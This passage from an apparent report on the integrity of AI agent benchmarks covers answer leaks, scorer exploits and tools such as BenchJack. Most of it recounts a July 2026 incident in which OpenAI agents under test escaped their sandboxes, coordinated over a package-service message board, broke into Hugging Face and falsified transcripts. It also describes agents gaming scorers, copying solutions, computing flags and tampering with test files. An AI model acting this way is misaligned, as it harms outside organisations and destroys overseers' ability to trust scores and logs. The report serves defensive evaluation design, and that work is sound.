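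Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, measured how much the leak raised scores on SWE-Bench Pro. After they cleaned the history, the largest drop was from 57.45% to 50.58%. Some models were not affected, so the leak could also change how models ranked. Gupta and colleagues also tried to reproduce 66 scores that developers had published, and found only five higher than their own results could explain. Four of those five were on SWE-Bench Pro, which suggests that the leak had inflated some published scores.

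An agent that copies a repair might have been able to solve the task without it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that IQuest-Coder-V1's developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, and that about a quarter of the model's correct answers came from the version history. If it could not have solved any of those tasks without copying, its score would have fallen to about 61%, but the corrected score was 76.2%.

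### Finding the solution and gaming the scorer

In late 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests AI models, searched its old logs for cheating. It used an AI tool to flag suspicious runs, and people then checked each apparent success. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it, so a model can cheat without breaking a stated rule. CAISI's *Background* explains that the evaluator's intention matters because a score obtained through a loophole does not measure what its readers think it does.

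Hamin and Edelman distinguish solution contamination, in which the agent finds information that reveals the solution, from grader gaming, in which it meets the scoring criteria without doing the task. Contamination occurred on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles that each hide a secret string. Some agents found the string or a full walkthrough on the web. Agents also found one string that CAISI had mistakenly left in a settings file.

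An example of grader gaming comes from CVE-Bench, where agents have to attack a server through a particular known flaw. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to use the flaw to put the server into an endless loop. Instead, it sent random data until the server stopped responding. The scorer checked only whether the server was still responding, so GPT-4o passed.

Successful cheating accounted for at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench and about the same share on SWE-bench Verified, but 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. In about 2,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found two solutions based on newer code. Claude Opus 4 looked at later commits in the version history but never at the actual fix.

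These figures are lower bounds, and the models are now old. Failed attempts were much more common. Every model guessed at a secret string on Cybench at least once, but no guess succeeded. Several models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, which failed because the scorer restores those files before it runs the tests. The UK's AI Security Institute later gave five newer models hacking tasks with clear rules, and all five tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

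CAISI's rules had been less clear. It had not told agents not to look up Cybench solutions. On CVE-Bench, it had banned looking up any additional information, although it considered downloading the target's source code reasonable. Under such rules, a model that follows the instructions literally can score lower than an equally able one that ignores them.

### Searching the web for the test

Agents that can search the web may find the test itself. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) gave three search agents from Perplexity the questions from three public benchmarks and recorded every page they retrieved. They counted a question as contaminated if an agent retrieved a copy of it from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data sets and models. This happened for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert questions. The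 share was about 1% for SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, and between 2% and 4% for the science test GPQA.

To check whether the contaminated questions were just easier than the rest, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked them again. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. Even if this means 15 percentage points, the leak would have raised the total score on Humanity's Last Exam by only about half a point.

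Blocking one site doesn't remove copies elsewhere. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA also fell when Han and colleagues limited the agents to pages from before each benchmark's release. The agents may have lost access to discussions or copies of the test, but the filter also removed newer pages that were legitimately useful. The size of the problem also depends on the search tool, since agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face.

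In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for leaks anywhere on the web. They tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions. They distinguished between search results that only pointed to a benchmark, pages that contained the question without its answer, and pages that contained both. Only pages that included the answer clearly helped the agent. The table shows how often the agent found such a page and how it scored with and without web search.

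| Benchmark | Questions | Agent found the answer | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| MMLU, medical part | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical part | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |

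Most of the improvement from searching probably did not come from leaked answers. On MedXpertQA, for example, search raised the score by 12 points although the agent found a leaked answer for fewer than one question in 100. On MedMCQA, where leaks were most common, leaving out the questions with a leaked answer lowers the score from 87.3% to about 85%.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues say that leaks inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam. That seems too high. The agent found the answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could have raised its score by at most two points. The 4% is close to the gap between its score on all questions and its score on those whose search results did not point to a benchmark. Those questions may have been harder.

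Tracking the agent's answer as it works through each question gives better evidence. On MedMCQA, its current answer was right 19% of the time just before it opened a page with the solution and 79% just after. Wang, Zhang and colleagues counted an agent as wrong if it had not yet answered, which explains part of this jump.

They also checked Google's Gemini Deep Research on 100 MedQA questions. It visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of them, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without. A high leak rate makes a score hard to trust, but it is a poor measure of how much the score is inflated.

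### An audit of nine leaderboard set-ups

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard runs agents on a range of public benchmarks. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (October 2026), Yang, Qin and colleagues examined nine of its set-ups, each a benchmark with the agents that run on it. They looked for three ways answers could reach a model: it could have seen them in training, it could retrieve them during the test, or the leaderboard's own software could include them in the model's instructions or examples.

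They coded a channel as open if they found a confirmed leak or all the conditions for one, and as partial if they found only some of the conditions. They coded it as closed only if complete evidence ruled out a leak, so a missing log never counted in a benchmark's favour. If there was too little evidence to decide, they coded the channel as unknown.

| Channel | Open | Partial | Closed | Unknown |
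|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval during the test | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The leaderboard's own software | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

None of the 27 ratings across the nine benchmarks was "closed", but Yang and colleagues confirmed leaks in only four set-ups, all through the leaderboard's software. The leaks in AssistantBench, SciCode and the airline part of TAU-bench were still present, while the USACO leak was in an earlier version. They did not confirm that any agent they audited had retrieved answers. Another agent had visited copies of the GAIA benchmark 29 times, but they declined to count this against the agent in their sample and left that entry unknown.

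The ratings involve a fair amount of judgement. Two authors rated everything separately and at first agreed on whether there had been a leak, and of what kind, in only four of the nine set-ups. One of them then proposed how to settle each disagreement, and the other changed only one proposal.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether models remember SWE-bench Verified from training. Earlier researchers had found that models could often name the file that needed repair from the bug report alone, and did so more often for SWE-bench than for other projects. That difference could also be because SWE-bench's reports are clearer, so Yang and colleagues paired each of 199 tasks with a similar non-benchmark bug from the same project. They discarded about half the pairs because at least one of the two reports already named the file.

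In the remaining 100 pairs, GPT-4.1 included a correct file among its three guesses for 71% of the SWE-bench bugs and 61% of the others. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 64% and 57%. Both gaps point towards memorisation, but the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4.1's gap runs from −3 to +23 points, so the result is inconclusive.

A second test asked the models to reproduce the repair itself. Human readers found five answers that clearly reproduced part of the real repair, but the scorer caught only one of these and wrongly flagged two others. Yang and colleagues drew no conclusion from this test. Without the human check, they might have reported that models hardly ever reproduce repairs.

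### Near-perfect scores without solving a task

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a program to get high scores on agent benchmarks without solving the tasks. In April 2026, it scored 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, which tests the use of a desktop computer (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*). In May, Wang, Li and colleagues described BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to study a benchmark's software, find its weaknesses and build a working exploit. They tried it on ten benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine.

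BenchJack found 219 flaws, grouped into eight classes. Some concern access, such as answers stored where the agent can read them or permissions it does not need. Others concern the scorer, which may accept a loosely matching answer, run the agent's code, or use a language-model judge that the agent's text can manipulate. Many of the flaws affected a single task, but the most damaging affected the whole benchmark, usually because the agent and the scorer shared an environment or because the scorer relied on a result that the agent could alter.

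SWE-bench Verified has a flaw of this kind. Its scorer restores the original test files but doesn't remove files the agent added. The testing software automatically loads a certain type of settings file, and nine lines in such a file were enough to make the software report every test as passed.

These scores show what an attacker who has studied the scorer can achieve. They do not measure how often models cheat when simply asked to do the task, and in CAISI's logs models seldom cheated successfully. But developers train models to raise scores, and a model that happens to find a flaw in the scorer during training can learn to exploit it.

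Wang, Li and colleagues also had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks, after which the original exploits almost completely stopped working. But BenchJack found new exploits when it attacked again, and only four of the repairs had cut the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly vulnerable, because patching the code cannot easily separate a scorer from an agent when the benchmark's design puts them together.

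On four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair cut the vulnerable share to below 10%, and to zero on OSWorld and the web-browsing test WebArena. BenchJack could still have missed vulnerabilities, because the attacker and the defender were both built on Anthropic's Claude Code and may well have had the same blind spots.

### Cleaning the environment and testing the scorer

A host can start by cleaning the image, the saved copy of the environment from which it launches each sandbox. Gupta and colleagues measured the benefit of removing later commits. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, deletes the whole version history, gives the agent a new one with a single commit, and restores the original only for scoring. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a simpler option, which is to ban the two Git commands that agents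 mostly use to read the history and to fail any run that uses them. This leaves the answers in place, and other Git commands can display them.

The scorer should run in an environment the agent has never had access to. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) tested a script that repaired nothing but replaced the program that runs the tests with one that always reports success, and the old scorer gave it full marks. Some real agents had altered software libraries stored on the test machine. Neither change shows up in the list of changes an agent submits. Dan and colleagues now copy only the submitted changes into a fresh container and run the tests there. They did not report how much this alone changes scores. It would not stop the settings-file trick by itself, since that file is part of the submission.

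Running an agent that does nothing is a simple test of the scorer, because any points it gets must be a mistake. On the 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, an empty submission always fails and the official repair always passes. These checks are only a minimum, and they can miss exploits such as the script that replaced the test program. Dan and colleagues also found a task to add a cache (a temporary data store) whose tests covered only error handling, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed.

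They discarded 33 tasks for weak tests of this sort. Other tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions, often because they required something that the instructions did not mention. To check a corrected instruction, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the official repair had to solve the task from the text alone. This is probably the best check of a scorer in any of these studies, but the review took 23 engineers a total of 404 hours.

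A platform can also include tasks that nobody can solve honestly, so that every pass points to cheating or a broken scorer. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks with such tasks, and some leading models cheated in most cases, according to CAISI.

Hosts should also read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with AI reviewers that flag too much, showing them the intended solution, combining the verdicts of several models, and having people check the results. Publishing transcripts also helps. SWE-bench had published its transcripts, so outsiders could go back and assess how the history leak had affected its leaderboard. There is little evidence on how much such reviews miss. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that their AI judge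 caught 83% of leaked answers on Medbullets, but there were only about a dozen.

Restricting the network had the largest measured effect. While Dan and colleagues were revising SWE-Bench Pro, a leading model copied the official solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Dan and colleagues also cite another team that blocked leaks on the same benchmark, after which 186 of a model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. The 15 give some idea of how much results vary by chance, so the leaks probably account for most of the 186.

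Agents also look up solutions they hardly need. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the revised tasks without web access. In 25 of 642 runs with web access, it downloaded the project it was supposed to repair. The benchmark can make this easier. In a case from *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 downloaded a project and copied the repair from it, and the task's name contained the identifier of the commit the task was built from.

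Dan and colleagues let the agent contact only the model that runs it. Many tasks need more access, so other hosts use an allow-list of sites the agent may reach. Cursor's list contains only sites that distribute software packages. Even those sites can expose the answer. CAISI caught the model o3 installing the newest version of a library to read the repaired code. Installing the required packages before the test, or offering only versions from before the repair, would be safer. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline but allows package installation and access to some approved sites in its hacking tests.

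An allow-list must also suit the test, because a source that is safe for one benchmark may contain the answers to another. The search agent Valyu, which seems to use selected sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers to 100 MedQA questions, but its leak rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. An allow-list also fails if the agent can get around it, as agents under test did in July 2026.

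## Agents under test attack their hosts: the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. No person had told them to do this. They were trying to pass a benchmark called ExploitGym, which OpenAI was hosting on its own systems with its own copy of the scorer.

Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which describes an attack by an unidentified AI system. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an outside view of what the agents had done and why. Two of them work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the third works for Redwood Research,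 an AI safety group.

### ExploitGym and its flags

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. Its 898 tasks are based on real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine used by Chrome and related browsers, and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The program it has to attack runs in a separate environment, which also holds a flag, a string of characters that the agent can read only if it gains rights it should not have. The agent submits this flag to prove that it got in.

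An agent can capture a flag without using the flaw named in the task. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, it captured 210 flags, but only 120 through the intended flaw. They therefore had AI judges read the record of each successful run and reject flags captured in other ways. OpenAI left this second check out of its internal version.

OpenAI also ran the test with its safeguards off. Its commercial products filter out requests for help with hacking, and when Wang, Schiller and colleagues turned these filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any task. A score obtained that way would not have measured the model's skill, and any host measuring dangerous abilities faces the same problem. But OpenAI's evaluation also lacked two other protections that its customers get: instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI also didn't run the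 monitors that it used elsewhere to read its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down as it works. OpenAI therefore relied almost entirely on the sandbox and the network around it to contain the agents.

### Warnings in May and June

The sandboxes had no direct internet access. Agents often need to install software packages, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a commercial program that fetches packages from the internet and keeps copies for internal use. This solved a problem that ITU's design had left open, but it connected every sandbox to a machine that was online.

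On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning Artifactory into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them reach the internet through Artifactory. An internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access at about that time.

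Agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory on 26 June. The next day, a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning OpenAI's internal research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other machines. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

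It continued for another week, until the agents' traffic made Artifactory unavailable on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered the stolen administrator rights, fixed the flaw that had allowed the theft and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response did not know how important the message board was, although other staff had seen it in May and again in June. The response did not address the agents' tendency to look for such flaws.

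### The break-in and its discovery

| Date (UTC) | What the agents did | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 July | | OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | |
| 9 July | Took over another benchmark's application at Modal, a cloud company | |
| 10 July | Found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet | |
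| 11 July | Extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server, then ran their own code on it | |
| 12 July | Gained administrator-level access to groups of Hugging Face servers | |
| 13 July | Copied private source code | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
| 17 July | | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI received an alert and began stopping the runs |
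| 20 July | | The two companies linked their investigations |
| 21 July | | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

Less than two days after the rebuilt Artifactory came online, agents got through it to the internet again. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them found the new message board. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Most were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

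The agents divided up the work. One with an unusually large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and some of the recipients passed parts of theirs on. Other agents recruited those that had nearly used up their budgets to try experiments that were likely to ruin the recruits' runs but would show the group how the test system reacted. An agent working alone could not have learned this way, because it would have had no second attempt. The cooperation was often clumsy, and agents complained on the board that others were blocking their work or ignoring requests to pause.

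Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% joined in. A few refused, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". Another noted that the task did not cover attacking an outside company and paused. When a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent took this as authorisation and went ahead.

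The agents ran code on 41 of the servers that Hugging Face uses to process data sets. They took credentials for its databases, cloud accounts and messaging system, and copied four private code repositories. They also took private files from CyberGym, a hacking benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym, although the attack had nothing to do with CyberGym's host. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and data sets on its site.

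The application at Modal was also running CyberGym. A Modal customer had put the application on the internet without a login, much as the symptom-checker group had done with its practice platform. Once the agents controlled the application, they used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal said its own platform remained secure.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with an AI system that sorts its security alerts. The company first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial AI models, but they blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack code. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model ready before they need it. A benchmark host that does this also avoids sending any test material in its logs to an outside company.

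OpenAI did not at first connect Hugging Face's announcement with its own evaluations. Its monitoring tool raised an alert about Artifactory at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool, and took over part of the system that ran the test. OpenAI recognized the link to Hugging Face only on 20 July, when it found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

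### Six assumptions that failed

The security of the evaluation rested on six assumptions, and each protected something different.

| Assumption | Asset at risk | Boundary that failed | A better arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sandboxes keep runs apart | The independence of each result, and every system the agents could reach | Between the sandboxes and the package service | A separate, read-only set of packages for each run |
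| A shared login allows only downloads | Control of the package service | Between an ordinary user and an administrator | A short-lived login for each run, with no right to write |
| An agent must break in to learn the flag | The answers | Between the published benchmark and OpenAI's private test | Flags based on a secret that changes with every run |
| Every task has an honest solution | The meaning of the score | Between the assigned target and everything else | A way to report that a task is impossible |
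| The transcript shows what the agent did | The logs | Between the sandbox and the system that records the run | A record made where the agent cannot reach it |
| Somebody will stop a dangerous run | Outside companies and the host's own network | Between the staff who saw the alerts and those in charge | An automatic pause until somebody has explained the alert |

A diagram with two sandboxes shows a path between them through Artifactory, but on a diagram with only one, the first assumption would probably have looked reasonable. Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate, so an agent could see what others were fetching even before any of them left a message. It also had previously unknown flaws, eight of which its maker, JFrog, later listed in the notes to a new version (Willison, 2026). A host could hardly have found them all in advance, but it could have loaded the packages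 before the run and then disconnected Artifactory.

Control of Artifactory also endangered the test material, because the programs that agents had to attack came through the same service. One agent replaced a test program there with an altered copy. In a run that used the copy, the agent would have been attacking a target it had prepared itself, but OpenAI found no evidence that any run did.

OpenAI had given many of its research runs the same Artifactory login. After the July outage it removed this login from new runs. This was sensible but not enough, because the service still allowed anonymous users to write to it, so the second message board did not require a login.

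The agents worked out the flags within a few hours. ExploitGym's method of generating them was public, and OpenAI's copy used it unchanged, so an agent could calculate the flag for any task without attacking anything. One agent captured its flag in the normal way and confirmed that it matched the calculated one. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained a flag, so it would have accepted calculated flags, and a perfect score would no longer have been evidence of hacking ability.

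Some tasks were impossible. Wang, Schiller and colleagues had warned that some of the flaws might not allow an attack and that they did not have a known solution for every task. In OpenAI's evaluations, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

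The true number of faulty tasks may be higher than OpenAI's figure. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that between 30% and 40% of the targets are impossible to attack through the intended flaw, which would be at least 269 tasks. OpenAI's figure is probably lower because its scorer also counted flags that agents captured through other flaws.

The July incident also shows a risk of planting impossible tasks to catch cheats. A persistent agent with a large budget may search for days for a way around the task, so a host should use such tasks only in a sandbox it would trust to hold an attacker. The host could also offer "this task is impossible" as an answer and give credit when it is correct.

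The transcripts were unreliable too. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (about 7%). The agents had gained control of part of the system that carries out their actions, so a transcript could show one action when the agent had performed another. All the falsifications the researchers found were small, obvious tests of the technique. The 7% is a minimum, because the search missed some altered transcripts that people later noticed, and at least a fifth of the agents had expressed clear interest in tampering.

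OpenAI plays this down in its report, saying that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the transcripts it gave the investigators, which contained altered results. The investigators thought an AI judge would have read the same kind of transcript. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI keeps a second record that the agents can't reach. A host that relies on transcripts to detect cheating, as CAISI recommends, needs such a record, preferably one that reveals later changes.

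### What the agents were looking for

In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken into Hugging Face "to obtain test solutions" from its production database. It described them as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' messages and written reasoning that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked.

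Many of the agents had already calculated their flags instead of capturing them in the intended way. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a judge to read their transcripts and reject such flags. They called an agent "poisoned" once a calculated flag appeared in its transcript. Hundreds of agents therefore worked on ways to make a calculated flag look legitimate. They hoped that records of earlier ExploitGym runs, stored on Hugging Face, would show how the judge made its decisions. OpenAI had not installed the judge, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags on the first evening and passed.

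The figures for the unsolved tasks support this explanation. Many of the agents had already concluded that their task was impossible, which would leave no solution to steal. But some agents did look for solutions. The one that broke into the application at Modal was looking for an earlier run there that had solved its task. A record of an old run could contain a solution and the scorer's verdict on it, so an agent could have sought the same file for either reason.

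OpenAI has since moved closer to the investigators' view. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still calls the search for solutions a primary driver, but adds that in many cases agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag, because of what they believed about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues probably explain the main motive better, since the agents discussed the scorer at length and organised most of their work around it.

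Better protection of stored solutions would have done little to stop agents that already had the right answer and were looking for a way to get it accepted. Flags that the agents could not calculate would have prevented that effort, though agents with impossible tasks might still have looked for another way to pass.

### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing. OpenAI limited the period they could examine to 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's own cluster. The agreed questions also did not cover how the behaviour had developed in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how good OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were.

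The investigators could not run the internal model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and limited them to 30 verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning. They state that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where they noted it. They also admit that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

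The main limit on the investigation was the amount of material. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. It did overlook a large amount of data when preparing one draft chart, and in another case it summarised an agent's plainly deceptive action without making clear that the action was deceptive.

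These limits affect some findings more than others. The message count is fairly reliable because it comes from a copy of the board itself, although agents also communicated elsewhere. The investigators could trace well over 95% of a random sample of messages to agents in their collection. Claims about why agents acted as they did depend more on which passages a model chose, and the investigators warn that the model may have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was.

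OpenAI had faced demands for more information since July. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident two days after the announcement. When the outside investigation appeared on LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one commenter criticised OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the US agency that investigates air crashes, and wanted the law to require this if companies would not agree to it.

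METR has also asked for more access than it got in this case. It wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then, METR had counted 44 cases in which leading companies' agents defied their users, escaped from a test or made up results.

### What OpenAI changed

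OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and removed Artifactory from the research environment where the agents had been running. By 25 July it had stopped all use of the internal model. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

In its longer-term plan, OpenAI assumes that agents may take over any single sandbox, service or server. It now requires high-risk evaluations to run inside virtual machines, with two independent layers of network control. It has barred these runs from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, except for a controlled store of web pages that some tasks need. It is also adding tripwires and building tools that can stop every run of a particular evaluation at once.

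AI monitors must now read the reasoning and actions of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever those models use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under that rule, the run that responders examined on 27 June should have stopped that day.

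OpenAI says that its present monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI had studied the incident and improved the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour, so the test favours them, and they may do less well against something new. Staff had also received a correct alert two weeks before the break-in and let the run continue, so the rule about pausing may matter more than getting alerts sooner.

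In a preliminary experiment, OpenAI reran ExploitGym after giving models the instructions and software that its customers use. The models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This suggests that a host can switch off the filters that block hacking and still use firm instructions to discourage the agent from attacking systems outside the task. OpenAI's report does not show whether such instructions also lower the test score, which a host would need to know before adopting them.

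OpenAI is also changing how it trains its models. It wants to reward them for recognising a broken task and stopping, and to teach them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. A host that tests other companies' models cannot rely on this, because it has no say in their training and the next model it receives may be as persistent as the one in July.

### Other incidents and the European inquiries

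Anthropic had an incident similar to OpenAI's over the summer, when one of its Claude models reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also taken unintended actions on real websites.

That month, the European Commission began asking questions about both companies' summer incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Commission's AI Office found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests for information. The requests covered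 security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had attacked any organisation based in the EU.

The Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it applies to incidents during tests. People familiar with the inquiries told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption applies, a company's internal evaluations could largely fall outside the Act, even when the agents damage someone else's systems.

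By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Bloomberg reported that proceedings could begin in December or be delayed until January, and that the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

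## Checking which model answers: Llama 4 and substituted API models

During the July incident, OpenAI knew which models it was testing because it ran them itself. A host that tests a model over the evaluation connection needs another way to check which model produced the answers.

### What can go wrong on the connection

Outsiders on the network could read the test items, change an item on its way to the model, or change the answer on its way back. They could also set up a false endpoint and answer in the developer's place, or record a genuine answer and resend it later.

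The developer could have a different model or a person answer, perhaps only for requests it recognises as part of a test. A short time limit is no longer a practical defence against human helpers, because some models now reason for many minutes before they answer. Sending several hundred questions at once works better, because few companies could have that many experts on call.

Outages can spoil a run without any attack, as Epoch found with DeepSeek's model, but they can also be deliberate. If the host leaves unanswered questions out of the score, a developer can let the connection fail whenever its model is unsure. Counting them as wrong lets a competitor lower the score by flooding the endpoint with requests. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of companies that resell access to models, treated timeouts as missing, kept the first complete answer to each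 request and never let a retry replace it. A benchmark host could do the same, but it should also publish the number of missing answers and repeat the run with new items if more than a few are missing.

### Certificates, signatures and nonces

TLS (Transport Layer Security) is the standard protection for web traffic. The endpoint presents a certificate, in which a trusted authority confirms that a public key belongs to a particular name. The endpoint also proves that it holds the matching private key. The two sides then agree on temporary keys and encrypt everything they send. Each message includes a check value that lets the recipient detect any changes.

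Usually only the endpoint shows a certificate. With mutual authentication the host shows one too, and the developer can refuse requests from anyone else.

TLS protects a message only until somebody decrypts it, which may happen at an intermediary before the message reaches the developer. A digital signature stays with the message after decryption. If the host signs every request and the developer signs every answer, an intermediary can't change either unnoticed, and neither side can later deny what it sent. The host also adds a nonce, a random number used only once, to each request, and the developer signs the nonce, the question and the answer together. If an intermediary resends an old answer, the host can detect the replay because the nonce doesn't match.

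| What goes wrong | TLS with certificates on both sides | Signed messages with a nonce |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider reads the test items | Prevents it | No effect |
| Somebody alters a request or an answer | Prevents it, except at an intermediary that decrypts the traffic | Exposes it, even at an intermediary |
| A false endpoint answers | Prevents it unless the developer's key has leaked | Exposes it unless the developer's key has leaked |
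| Somebody sends an old answer again | Stops outsiders | Stops intermediaries too, but not the developer |
| Another model or a person answers | No effect | No effect |
| The developer treats test traffic specially | Makes it easier | Makes it easier |
| The connection fails | No effect | No effect |

These measures prove who controls the endpoint, but not which model runs there. A developer can use its genuine key to sign the new nonce together with the output of any model, or with an answer it stored last year.

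When the host authenticates itself by showing its certificate or signing a request, it also tells the developer that the request belongs to a test. The host needs to authenticate for the run itself, so any check on what the developer sells to other people has to go through an ordinary customer account.

### Llama 4 in second place and in 32nd

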